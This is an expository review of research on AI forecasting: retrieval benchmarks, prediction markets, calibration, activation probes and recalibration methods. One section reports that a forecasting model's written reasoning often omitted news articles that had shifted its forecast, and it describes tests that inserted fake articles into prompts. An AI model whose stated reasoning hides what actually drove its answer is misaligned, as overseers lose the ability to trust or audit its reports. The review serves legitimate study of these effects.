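Retrieval improved every model's score in every setting, by an average of 3.4 points when models had both sources. GPT-6 Astra's improvement is equivalent to a fall in the Brier score from 0.209 to 0.173. Kimi K3 did no better than the base rate without tools, but with tools it came within about a point of the leader.

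The models that read the most pages gained the most. The rank correlation between pages read and improvement was 0.83, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly. The correlation between a model's accuracy without tools and its improvement was only 0.24. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate model without tools, but it opened less than one page per question and gained 2.4 points, compared with 5.8 for Kimi K3.

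This is what the information view predicts, but eight models are a small sample, and each agent decided for itself how much to read. A more capable agent might both read more and make better use of each page. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) found that the same model did not always do better when it searched more. Claude Opus 4.5 did best relative to market prices when it made four to seven searches, and worse when it made thirteen or more. Lee and colleagues caution that harder questions may prompt more searches. A better test would set each agent's page limit at random.

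FABench could compare the models with prices on Polymarket, a prediction market, for 54 of its questions. Without retrieval, all eight models scored below the market, by 1.8 to 10.8 points. With both retrieval sources, six scored between 1.8 points below it and 2.7 points above it. Prices reflect what traders have learned, so the models may have trailed mainly because they had not seen the same public facts.

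The market was not always a hard benchmark, however. Of the 33 questions taken directly from Polymarket, half had attracted less than about $10,400 in bets over their lifetime. Lee and colleagues tested ten older models on 150 markets at Kalshi, another exchange. Four of the models beat the price just after a market opened, but none beat it just before closing or over the whole period.

### Why the archive matters

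Agents that search the live web can find the outcomes they are supposed to forecast, which inflates their scores. The archive prevents this because it contains only versions of pages from before 1 July.

The archive alone produced about four fifths of the average gain from both sources, so most of the improvement came from facts that were public on the forecast date rather than from leaked outcomes. The models' memories are also unlikely to explain the improvement, because remembered outcomes would have helped without tools too, and the best model scored only 55 points without them.

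Web search added the most in technology, health and culture. Questions in these domains are often about whether a product launch, drug approval or film opening will go ahead as planned, and the best sources are company and regulator pages that a news archive may lack. This also fits the information view, although leakage could have inflated the extra gain from the web.

The whole gain cannot be attributed to the added information, because retrieval also lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of seven of the eight models. Some of them may have scored better only because their probabilities were better calibrated. To separate the two effects, a tester would have to recalibrate each model's forecasts with and without retrieval, then compare the scores.

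An earlier FABench run also gave mixed results. On 232 questions dated 1 March 2026, the archive lowered the scores of two of the three models, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also did worse with web search than with no tools. Those agents could make only 20 tool calls per question.

### What retrieval did not fix

The FABench researchers also averaged the eight models' Brier scores on each question and compared the result with 0.25, the score for always saying 50%. When the models had both sources, 41 questions went from worse than 0.25 to better, and 11 went the other way. Another 76, about a quarter of the total, were worse than 0.25 with and without retrieval, including 28 on which no model scored better than 0.25.

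Retrieval worked well for the Bank of Korea's July decision. Given a long run of unchanged interest rates, the models without tools put the chance of another hold at 60–83%. With tools, they found reports of a split vote, the governor's guidance and accelerating inflation. Every model then cut its forecast to 30% or less, and the bank raised the rate.

The researchers traced eight questions in detail and describe three kinds of error:

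- **Trusting unofficial reports over newer official statements.** India's space agency had an uncrewed test flight pending, and the question was whether it would launch by 15 September. With web search alone, four models gave it a 50–75% chance. Two of them cited a launch window relayed on social media, even though the head of the programme had more recently said that the launch would come at the end of 2026 or later. The flight did not launch in time.
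- **Following a consensus that proved wrong.** The models gave a 72–99% chance that Disney's live-action *Moana* would take more than $56.6 million on its opening weekend. It took $43.1 million, less than any published forecast. Some models had found pessimistic forecasts and treated them as unlikely extremes.
- **Applying correct evidence to the wrong case.** Asked whether the US Mint would release a coin bearing Donald Trump's likeness by 15 September, the models relied on the long production schedule of one gold coin. The Mint released a different coin, worth $1, on a fast track that it had not announced.

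Only the launch case is clearly a failure to weigh available facts. Even there, more information helped, because only two models still gave the launch more than 30% once they also had the archive. No published forecast for *Moana* was low enough, so finding more of them would not have corrected the consensus. In the coin case, the models generalised badly from the gold coin, but the Mint had also kept its schedule secret, which counts as chance.

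Chance must account for some of the 76 stubborn questions too. Someone who correctly gives 70% to each of 100 events will score 0.49 on about thirty of them. The count therefore measures the error that remained after retrieval, but not how much of it a better forecaster could have avoided.

The calibration results are harder to reconcile with a pure information account. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra finished within one point of each other with both sources, yet Claude's ECE was 0.110 and Astra's was 0.058. With 287 questions in ten groups, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would typically show an ECE of 0.05 or 0.06 by chance, so Astra had little detectable calibration error. Claude's ECE implies a calibration error of at least 0.012 on the Brier scale (0.110 squared), though some of that is probably chance too. The two models' Brier scores differed by only about 0.008, so recalibration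 might bring Claude close to Astra, even though Claude opened about a fifth as many pages.

Combining the two sources also did not clearly improve on using one. When a model's three retrieval runs scored differently on a question, the run with both sources was best 32% of the time and worst 32% of the time. A third attempt with the same information would have done about as well. The archive and the web may have contained the same decisive facts, or the agents may have been unable to tell which source was better.

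### How added news can make a forecast worse

In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2025) gave four models 150 questions from forecasting sites, first without news and then with up to ten news snippets each. Averaged over the six categories, GPT-5's accuracy rose from about 63% to 66% with news, but the other three models became less accurate. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 40% to 68% on finance questions and fell from 64% to 44% on entertainment questions. Each category had only 25 questions, so a change of twenty points is a difference of five answers. The researchers also describe three ways the news misled the models.

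The first is recency bias, or giving too much weight to the latest reports. A model correctly predicted that the S&P 500 share index would not be above 6,050 on 13 June. After reading headlines about record highs and optimistic analysts, it wrongly predicted that the index would be above that level.

Models also gave too much weight to rumours. One had correctly given a low chance that US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June, citing precedent and how slowly policy changes. It raised its estimate after reading headlines that such a rise was likely, even though the question required the tariffs to be in force.

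Karkar and Chopra call the third problem definition drift. A model was asked whether applications to MATS would open in March, and it correctly took MATS to be an academic programme that usually opens applications that month. The news search then returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, and the model answered about the trucking show instead.

These models are old, but newer ones make similar mistakes, as the Indian launch shows. Lee and colleagues also found that search had uneven effects. It improved all ten of their models overall, but made forecasts worse in six of the 50 combinations of model and date. On political questions, it made forecasts worse for seven of the ten models. GPT-5.2 nearly matched the market on these questions without search, but with search its Brier score was 48% worse than the market's. The researchers give no margins of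 error for these comparisons.

Incomplete evidence can also be worse than none. Mohammadi, Gaur and Ferraro (2026), in *Experiments or Outcomes?*, asked five models whether scientific claims were feasible. The models saw either the claim alone or the claim with material from the paper behind it. The researchers separated descriptions of the paper's experiments from the outcomes, and in some runs revealed only a random half. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on claims from materials science:

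| Model | Claim alone | Half the experiments | All the experiments | All the outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68 | 67 | 70 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 52 | 55 | 64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67 | 48 | 53 | 66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64 | 53 | 57 | 66 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 65 | 55 | 57 | 66 |

Four of the five models did worse when they read about experiments without the results, and worse still when they read about only half of them. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that models match evidence to a claim by topic, rarely check whether it tests the claim, and draw overly strong conclusions from partial evidence.

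They also conclude that outcomes tend to improve accuracy, but the evidence for this is weak. In the table, outcomes slightly raised accuracy for three models and lowered it for two. The gains were larger on a second dataset, but every claim there was feasible, so a model could score higher just by labeling more claims feasible.

The models in this experiment were assessing finished research rather than forecasting, but they still got about a third of the materials-science claims wrong when given the reported outcomes. Some of the outcome summaries may have been incomplete, but a simple shortage of facts does not explain that result well.

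### Was the decisive fact ever retrieved?

Defenders of the information view can answer most of this by blaming retrieval. An agent that forecasts badly after reading ten pages may have read the wrong ones. The decisive fact could have been on a page that the search engine ranked fortieth, or in a document the agent never looked for. Bad retrieval would also explain why added news made forecasts worse, since the model in the MATS example had received articles about trucks.

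*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) offers some support for this reply. It describes a test in which models searched for sources about events that had already happened, so accurate information was available. The sources helped with widely covered events but often hurt when the answer depended on a precise figure, such as an approval rating. Models can have trouble finding or picking out a fact even when it is public.

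The results from Chi and colleagues are less favourable to this view. After each event, they compiled the sources that helped explain the outcome, then checked what share of an agent's cited sources were among them. For agents that searched but did not build a map of causes, the share was 63.7% when the forecast was right and 61.5% when it was wrong. The sources cited in wrong forecasts were therefore almost as relevant as those cited in right ones, though a relevant article may not contain the decisive fact.

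Wu, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested the reply more directly in *RAP*. They asked models whether particular lines of AI research had gained or lost share among the papers in their field between the first and second halves of the past year. They then compared each agent's answer with the one implied by the papers it had retrieved.

| Model | Retrieved papers imply the right answer | Model gives the right answer |
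|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 77.0% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 76.2% | 63.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 64.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 66.5% | 56.2% |

GPT-6 Sol would have reduced its error by about four percentage points by following its papers. The other 23 points would have remained because the papers supported the wrong answer. For Qwen3.8-27B, the figures were about 13 and 24. Every model lost more because its papers were unrepresentative than because it misread them, which favours the information view on this task. The comparison is imperfect because the calculation used topic labels that the agents could not see, and a skilled reader might infer more from the papers than counting them shows.

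Those questions concerned changes that had already occurred. When Wu and colleagues asked about the next six months, search did not help. GPT-6 Sol was right 53.1% of the time without search and 52.7% with it, barely better than guessing. The existing papers may have contained little that would predict the next ones, in which case most of the error was chance, or they may have contained clues that the model could not use.

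More reading also brought no measurable benefit in *rTaste* (2026), where AI agents designed experiments and forecast the results. A model that saw only the starting paper and the written plans forecast about as well as the agents that had done the background research. Their Brier scores differed by 0.006, within the margin of error. The plans may already have contained everything useful the agents had found.

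A decisive test would control what the model reads. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026) describes a suitable design for scientific problems. The model gets the problem alone, then with the key concepts needed to solve it, then with the relevant documents, and then with those documents mixed with distracting ones. The drop in performance from the second condition to the third shows how much the model loses by having to extract the concepts itself, and the drop from the third to the fourth shows the harm from irrelevant material. Two tests of scientific prediction do part of this. SciPredict supplies background knowledge, and CUSP restricts search.

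A tester could add the document that supposedly mattered to an agent's record of what it read, then ask for a new forecast. If forecasts improve substantially over many questions, the agents lacked information. If they barely change, or if the document was already in the record, the agents had the fact and failed to use it.

Choosing the document is the difficult part, because someone who knows that *Moana* opened badly will pick the gloomiest forecast, even though nothing on 1 July showed that it was the right one. People who do not know the outcomes should therefore choose the documents, both for questions the agents got right and for those they missed.

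## The view that AI forecasts fail because confidence is misjudged

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* reports that when the forecasting model EF-8B gives an answer 93% confidence, the answer is right 70% of the time. At 75% confidence, it is right only 44% of the time. Recalibration based on these figures would correct the model's confidence without giving it any more news articles.

People who hold the calibration view think that many AI forecasting errors come from misjudged confidence. If they are right, recalibration or training the models to state better probabilities would help more than additional search.

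### Overconfidence on hard questions

Psychologists have found the same fault in people. In 1977 Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff asked volunteers whether each of 12 children's drawings came from Europe or Asia, and how sure they were. According to Plous, in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, the volunteers were right 53% of the time, but their average confidence was 68%. When they used market reports to predict whether 12 stocks would rise or fall, they were right 47% of the time and 65% confident. The gap shrank on easier questions, and people who got more than about 80% right were often underconfident, a pattern called the hard–easy effect.

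People tend to look overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, and Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) point out in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* that this is partly arithmetic. When a question has two possible answers, the confidence scale runs from 50%, a pure guess, to 100%. A group that gets half the answers right therefore cannot be underconfident, and a group that gets them all right cannot be overconfident, so any sloppiness in using the scale will produce this pattern.

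Luck has a similar effect. Suppose four groups are all 75% confident and would all be right 75% of the time in the long run. On one short test, two get 80% right and the other two get 70%. The unlucky groups look overconfident by five points, and their questions look harder, although the groups' results differ only by chance.

The choice of questions also matters, because quiz writers like surprising answers, which mislead people who rely on clues that usually work. Juslin and colleagues compared 95 sets of results from questions that experimenters had picked with 35 sets from questions drawn at random from a defined group, such as all the large cities in Germany.

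| Questions | Average confidence | Correct answers | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked by experimenters | 73% | 64% | 9 points |
| Drawn at random | 73% | 72% | 1 point |

Confidence was the same for the picked and the random questions, and only accuracy differed. Difficulty does not explain all of the difference in overconfidence, because among hard sets on which people got 65% right, overconfidence was 10 points for the picked questions and 5 for the random ones. When Juslin and colleagues also corrected some of their own data for luck and for the ends of the scale, the hard–easy effect fell by about two thirds, and the remainder was too small to distinguish from zero.

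AI testers often pick hard questions because easy ones do not separate good models from bad. A model that looks overconfident on such a test might be well calibrated on ordinary questions. Its confidence on the hard questions is still too high and will mislead anyone who relies on it, but a correction fitted to those questions could make its forecasts on ordinary ones too cautious.

### Questions from a prediction market

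KalshiBench avoids much of this problem by drawing questions at random from a real market. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gave five models 300 yes-or-no questions from the Kalshi exchange, all of which resolved after 1 October 2025. The models saw only the question and the rules for resolving it. Nel instructed them to answer yes or no, then give the probability of yes, and to be calibrated.

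Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.120. It gave 20 events a chance of 90% or more, and 14 of them happened. The other four models had ECEs between 0.284 and 0.395, and their Brier scores were worse than if they had always forecast 40%, the base rate. GPT-5.2, which ran with extended reasoning, had the worst ECE. Nel concludes that longer reasoning harms calibration.

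The figures for those four models are doubtful, however. The models were supposed to give the probability of yes, so a model that was 95% sure of "no" should have written 5. GPT-5.2 answered yes to only 69 questions, yet it gave a probability above 50% on 299. It probably reported its confidence in whichever answer it chose, so the analysis would have counted a confident no as a confident yes. DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen seem to have done the same on many questions, while Claude's answers and probabilities mostly agree.

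The average confidence in the chosen answer avoids most of the confusion, since "no, 95" and "no, 5" both count as 95% confidence in no:

| Model | Correct answers | Average confidence | Gap in points | Published ECE | Yes answers | Yes probabilities above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 4.5 | 0.120 | 109 | 123 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 9.4 | 0.284 | 96 | 257 |
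| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 12.3 | 0.298 | 81 | 222 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | 14.8 | 0.395 | 69 | 299 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 16.0 | 0.297 | 72 | 180 |

All five models were overconfident on this measure too, but by 4 to 16 points rather than as much as 40. When they were more than 90% sure, they were wrong between 15% and 32% of the time. The case against extended reasoning looks weaker here, since GPT-5.2 was no more overconfident than Qwen. Nel also did not test GPT-5.2 with less reasoning, which would have been the direct comparison.

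Claude's results are detailed enough to break down its Brier score with Murphy's identity. The score of 0.227 is its calibration error (about 0.020) minus its resolution (0.034) plus the outcome variance (0.241). Perfect recalibration would have lowered the score to about 0.207, and even that is optimistic because some of the measured calibration error is due to chance.

So recalibration would have removed only about a tenth of Claude's error. Missing information probably accounts for a good part of the rest, because Claude had no search tool and the questions resolved at least five months after its training cutoff. KalshiBench therefore does not support the view that miscalibration is the main reason its best forecaster went wrong.

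### Predicting the results of experiments

The most striking failure of confidence is in predicting the results of scientific experiments. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models to predict the outcomes of 405 experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The experiments came from papers published after March 2025, and the researchers turned off web search so the models could not look up the results. Some questions were multiple-choice, some asked for a description of the outcome, and some asked for a number that had to fall within a range set by experts.

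The models got between 14% and 26% right. Human experts, each working in their own subfield, got about 20%, so the best models were slightly more accurate than the experts.

The experts and the models also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment. The experts were right about 5% of the time on the experiments they rated least predictable and about 80% of the time on those they rated most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave. The models' ratings of confidence and difficulty were no more informative.

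The 80% figure must come from a minority of the questions, because experts who were right only 20% of the time overall could have given the top rating to at most a quarter of them. Those are still the questions a laboratory would want to identify, because it could skip the experiments or give them lower priority.

Sehwag and colleagues call the models' failure poor calibration. In the terms of Murphy's identity it is also a lack of resolution, and recalibration cannot repair that. Suppose a model is 90% confident in half its answers and 50% confident in the other half, and is right 20% of the time in both halves. Scoring its confidence against whether each answer was right gives

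calibration error = 0.5(0.9 − 0.2)² + 0.5(0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.29

resolution = 0

outcome variance = 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16

The Brier score is 0.45. Recalibration replaces both probabilities with 20%, which lowers the score to 0.16. The model then has the same confidence in every answer, like the base-rate forecaster.

Suppose an expert considers four fifths of the questions unpredictable, and is right on 5% of those and 80% of the rest. She too is right 20% of the time overall. If she states those two rates as her confidence, her Brier score is 0.07.

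One result suggests that the models had useful knowledge that their own ratings of predictability did not reflect. They were more accurate on experiments that human experts rated as more predictable, but their own ratings did not identify those experiments. A laboratory deciding how far to trust a model's forecast could therefore learn more by asking an expert how predictable the result is than by asking the model.

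Other results fit the calibration view less well. Giving the models background knowledge chosen by experts raised their accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average (1.2 to 5.8, depending on the model) but hardly changed their confidence. Missing facts were therefore a small part of the problem. When asked directly, the models correctly recalled more than 70% of those background facts. Most nevertheless did better when the prompt included the facts they could recall as well as the ones they couldn't. When the models wrote their own background notes, accuracy usually fell.

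Sehwag and colleagues also had a language model classify what went wrong in the incorrect answers. It found factual errors in about 80% of them, flawed reasoning in 87% and false certainty in 44%, and it put many answers in several categories. A language model's classification is only rough evidence, but it suggests that most of the wrong predictions came from faulty facts or reasoning, which lower confidence would not have corrected.

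### Whether models hold better probabilities than they state

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to estimate from these numbers whether the model's answer is right. They train it on answers already marked right or wrong and leave the model unchanged. If the probe's estimates are better than the model's stated confidence, the model contains information about whether its answer is right that is not reflected in that confidence.

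*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* tested this on open-ended questions about the news, such as where a court hearing would take place. The researchers tried probes on all 36 layers of EF-8B and chose the one on layer 21. They also trained probes for two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did something similar with factual questions, training a probe for Qwen3-14B on 10,000 questions from the trivia set TriviaQA and testing it on that set and three others.

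The table compares the probes with stated confidence. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Model and questions | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EF-8B, forecasts | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, forecasts | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
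| GLM-4.5-Air, forecasts | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-14B, EntityQuestions (facts) | 0.529 | 0.014 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-14B, NQ-open (facts) | 0.436 | 0.078 | 0.71 | 0.83 |

The probes were better calibrated than the stated confidence in every row of the table. This alone does not show hidden knowledge, because training a probe on right and wrong answers automatically calibrates it, and the stated confidence had no such correction. EF-8B's probe was no better than the model's stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. Ordinary recalibration of the stated confidence might have improved calibration as much.

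The higher AUROC in the other rows is stronger evidence. Recalibration that keeps forecasts in the same order cannot change AUROC, so these probes must have picked up information missing from the stated numbers. Part of the advantage on forecasts may be an artefact, since some of the text the probes read already contained the answer or a probability. After the researchers removed those cases, GLM-4.5-Air's probe still led clearly, by 0.11. GLM-4.7-Flash's lead shrank to 0.055, with a margin of error that just included zero.

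In the four-part division, an advantage of this kind falls under judgement loss. The model had drawn something useful from its facts, but the number it stated left that out, and correcting the number cannot recover it. Recalibration therefore cannot fix some of what supporters of the calibration view describe as misreported confidence.

Probes also have limits. EF-8B's probe became less accurate on questions from a different news source, Al Jazeera, where its ECE was 0.140, compared with 0.178 for stated confidence. Xi and colleagues found that their probe mostly detected which questions a model could answer. It was much weaker at picking the right answer from several attempts at one question, where it did about as well as taking the most common answer. On multiple-choice questions, when a model chose the same wrong option regardless of the order of the options, the probe still gave that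 option 67% on average, so a model that firmly believes something false looks much the same internally as one that is right.

Calibration error also makes up a far larger share of the Brier score on factual questions than in Claude's market forecasts. On SimpleQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, Qwen3-14B got about 7% right, and its stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.532. Its ECE of 0.661 implies that calibration error accounts for at least 0.44 of that score, or more than four fifths. Stating 7% confidence on every question would have scored about 0.06. Results on factual questions therefore exaggerate how much recalibration can improve forecasts.

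### Teaching a model to state better confidence

Most users have no access to a model's activations, so Xi and colleagues used the probe to create training data. They collected Qwen3-14B's answers, replaced the stated confidence in each with the probe's estimate, and trained the base version of the model on the edited text. On the three sets of factual questions not used in training, the average ECE fell from 0.542 to 0.113. A version trained with one average estimate per question reached 0.099. When the researchers trained on the same answers without replacing the confidence, the ECE was 0.522.

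Accuracy on those sets rose only from 26% to 28%, and it rose by a similar amount without the edited confidence. This is good evidence that a model can learn to report its uncertainty much better without learning many more facts, which is one part of the calibration view.

Training on resolved forecasting questions is a more direct approach. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025) describes a small model, OpenForecaster 8B, trained on questions generated automatically from daily news. Training improved the model's accuracy, calibration and consistency, and it matched much larger commercial models on events from May to August 2025. The method resembles the regular feedback that Plous says weather forecasters, professional oddsmakers and expert bridge players receive. These groups show little or no overconfidence.

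Such training does not always fully calibrate a model. EF-8B was also trained to forecast, and was told in its prompt that the score would penalise misplaced confidence. Its confidence still averaged about 50%, while 37% of its answers were right. Raising the randomness of its output made its answers to the same question disagree more, but its confidence barely changed.

### What the written reasoning leaves out

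Forecasting models usually write out their reasoning before they answer. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* gives two reasons to be cautious about using that reasoning to judge how much confidence a forecast deserves.

Reasoning changes the model's answers and confidence little. The researchers made EF-32B, a larger relative of EF-8B, answer immediately by giving it an empty reasoning section. On 67% of the test questions, its immediate answer matched its most common answer after reasoning. Its confidence on each question was nearly the same with and without reasoning, and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and led the model to settle on the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

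In most of those failures, the right answer was not among the model's candidate answers. That supports the information view, because adjusting confidence cannot add a missing answer. The researchers suggest using the spread of the immediate answers to decide where to search. In the third of questions with the widest spread, the model was right only 13% of the time, and the articles it had been given rarely mentioned the answer.

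The other reason is that the written reasoning can leave out what moved the forecast. The researchers took 354 questions and removed the news articles from EF-8B's prompt one at a time. In 460 cases, removing an article shifted the stated probability by more than five percentage points. In 107 of these, or 23%, the reasoning text changed no more than it would between two ordinary runs, so a reader would not have guessed that the missing article mattered.

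Each probability in this test was an average of only three runs, so some of the shifts may have been random, in which case there was no influence to disclose. But the probe's estimate also moved in these 107 cases, and 79% of the time it moved in the same direction as the forecast, which random variation in the final number alone would not explain.

The same researchers also inserted a fake article into the prompts for 489 questions. EF-8B's forecast shifted and its reasoning cited the article on 81% of the questions, while the forecast shifted without any mention of the article on only 2.5%. The reasoning was fairly reliable at disclosing the influence of a conspicuous false story, but less reliable for the ordinary articles that make up most of a model's evidence.

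### Partial and outdated knowledge

More knowledge does not always make confidence more accurate. In a 1965 experiment that Plous describes, Stuart Oskamp gave psychologists and students a case study of a young man in four parts and asked the same questions about him after each part. After the first part, they got 26% of the answers right and were 33% confident. Their confidence rose with every part, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. By the end, more than 90% were overconfident.

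Language models have a similar weakness. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models*, an ICML 2026 paper, compares models whose abilities were limited in different ways, for example by degrading their memory or cutting their reasoning short. Models with similar accuracy often differed greatly in how overconfident they were. Models with partial or outdated memory were substantially more overconfident than models with no relevant knowledge, and also more overconfident than models answering from supplied evidence.

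Every forecasting model's information is out of date because its training data ends at a cutoff. A model may give a confident forecast based on who led a company or where a share price stood a year ago, even though those facts have since changed. A model with no information about the company would have an obvious reason for caution.

If forecasts go wrong in this way, missing information and calibration error are partly the same problem. A current article would replace the outdated fact and could also remove the unjustified confidence. This might be why retrieval lowered the ECE of seven of the eight models on FABench. Recalibration would help less, because it applies a single rule to all forecasts, whether or not they rest on outdated facts.

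### Platt scaling

The commonest formula for recalibrating a forecast is Platt scaling. It works on the log odds of a probability, also called the logit:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 50% has a logit of 0, 90% has a logit of about 2.2, and 10% has a logit of about −2.2. Platt scaling replaces the stated probability p with a corrected probability q such that

logit(q) = a × logit(p) + b

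Setting the number a below 1 makes the forecasts less extreme, which corrects overconfidence, while setting it above 1 makes them more extreme. The number b moves every forecast up or down, which corrects a general tendency to lean too far toward yes or no. A tester chooses the a and b that give the corrected forecasts the best score on questions that have already resolved.

Take forecaster A, whose 90% forecasts came true 60% of the time and whose 10% forecasts came true 20% of the time. The values a = 0.408 and b = −0.490 correct both. For her 90% forecasts,

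logit(q) = 0.408 × 2.197 − 0.490 = 0.406

which is the logit of 60%. The same values also give a correction for probabilities she has never used before. If she now says 70%, the formula returns about 46%. That figure is a guess based on the shape of the curve, and only more forecasts could confirm it.

Platt scaling cannot fix confidence ratings that are unrelated to accuracy, like those in SciPredict. The fitted slope, a, would be close to zero, so every corrected rating would be nearly the same.

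Some models hedge too much and need a value of a above 1. The AIA Forecaster, for example, uses Platt scaling to push forecasts away from 50%. With a = 2 and b = 0, a forecast of 60% becomes 69%, and a forecast of 90% becomes 99%. The same correction would make an overconfident model much worse, so a tester has to know which fault a model has before choosing a remedy.

Using the same a and b for every question can also be too crude. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Kevin Murphy, 2026) describes BLF, a forecasting system that answers questions from several sources, including prediction markets and share price records. Events from some sources almost never happen, and a single correction for all sources tends to pull justified forecasts of 2% or 3% too far towards the middle. BLF therefore keeps one value of a but adjusts b separately for each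 source, with a penalty that keeps the adjustments small unless the data clearly support larger ones.

Murphy tested BLF on 400 ForecastBench questions, recalibrating each forecast with a correction fitted to other questions. Recalibration made no significant difference to the forecasts, which were already well calibrated. Removing web search, by comparison, lowered the Brier Index by 4.6 points. Recalibration did help a version with no search or tools. That version lost about 8 points on questions about data series after it received the base rates for each question type, and recalibration recovered 5 of them.

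A strong system with good search may have little calibration error left to remove. Misjudged confidence better explains the failures of weaker systems and of models that answer from memory alone.

### When a correction fails to transfer

A correction works only if future questions resemble the ones used to fit it. Xi and colleagues fitted Platt scaling to Qwen3-14B's stated confidence on TriviaQA, where it lowered the ECE from 0.178 to 0.047. With the same correction, the ECE on the three other sets of factual questions was 0.294. Isotonic regression, a more flexible method that can fit any rising curve, lowered the ECE to 0.013 on TriviaQA, but the ECE on the other sets was still 0.274.

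Both corrections improved on the uncorrected 0.542 but left the model badly overconfident. Qwen3-14B got 73% of the TriviaQA questions right and only 26% of the questions in the other set, while often stating high confidence on both. If a model said 90% every time, a correction fitted to TriviaQA would change this to 73%, which would be 47 percentage points too high on the other set. A formula can't detect this drop in accuracy from the stated confidence alone.

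The probe, which was also trained only on TriviaQA, had an ECE below 0.08 on all three of the other sets. Its estimates fell on harder questions because the activations differed between questions the model could answer and questions it could not. Its calibration did not transfer to mathematics problems, although it still ranked right answers above wrong ones.

The same problem arises when a forecasting system is used on a new question set. Kevin Murphy also tried shrinking BLF's forecasts towards 50% to allow for disagreement between its runs. This helped on 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament. On ForecastBench, the same fitting procedure resulted in no shrinkage, so a developer who had reused the Metaculus setting would have moved the forecasts too close to 50%.

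## The view that AI forecasts fail in weighing facts already at hand

A forecaster can have the decisive report and still misread it or give it too little weight. More searching would not fix this error. Recalibration would not help much either, because it does not identify which forecasts contain the error. If this is the main fault of AI forecasters, their developers should work on how models reason from evidence, rather than on search engines or correction formulas.

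In the four-part division, this error is judgement loss. Measuring it requires experiments that control what models read, and two large question sets from 2026 allow this. CUSP covers scientific advances and varies what the models can look up. BTF-2 mostly covers politics, regulation and economics, and gave four models the same documents.

### Mechanisms, feasibility and solutions

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, built CUSP from 4,760 scientific events between January 2024 and March 2026. Most are papers in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and the rest are widely read AI papers and record scores on AI benchmarks. GPT-4o turned the abstracts into 17,429 questions of four kinds:

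- **Feasibility:** will a method achieve a stated result by a given date, yes or no?
- **Mechanism:** which of four technical approaches will achieve it?
- **Solution:** what method would solve the problem, in the model's own words?
- **Date:** in which month will the result become public?

One of the events is a study of drugs that act on the same receptor as morphine. In mice, a small dose of one compound strengthened the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl without worsening fentanyl's effects on breathing and the heart. The feasibility question was whether such a result would appear by December 2025, and the mechanism question was a choice among four ways of designing the compound.

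The table shows how six models did on events after their training cutoffs. A separate language model graded the solutions from 0 to 10.

| Model | Mechanism | Feasibility | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79.2% | 49.1% | 5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 52.6% | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 58.9% | 48.0% | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o | 53.0% | 51.9% | 3.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 46.6% | 52.6% | 3.9 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 43.4% | 45.3% | 3.5 |
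| Random guessing | 25% | 50% | – |

GPT-5.4 usually recognised the approach that would work, but it did no better than chance at predicting whether a claimed result would be achieved. Its confidence was also better calibrated on mechanisms, where its expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.033, than on feasibility, where all six models had ECEs between 0.16 and 0.31. Wu and colleagues conclude that models can reason well about science without being able to forecast it.

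Recalibration would not make the feasibility answers useful. Over the whole question set, GPT-5.4 was 70% confident in them on average but right only half the time. Recalibrating would lower its confidence to about 50%, which would give the user no information.

The solution scores are weaker evidence. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, the grade for technical detail rose from 2.9 to 6.2, but the grade for matching the scientists' method rose only from 2.2 to 3.3. The grader's overall scores had a correlation of 0.34 with human experts' scores on a sample of 60 answers. A proposal that differs from the published method may also be sound, since laboratories can often solve a problem in several ways and chance affects which one appears first.

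### Are the altered claims really false?

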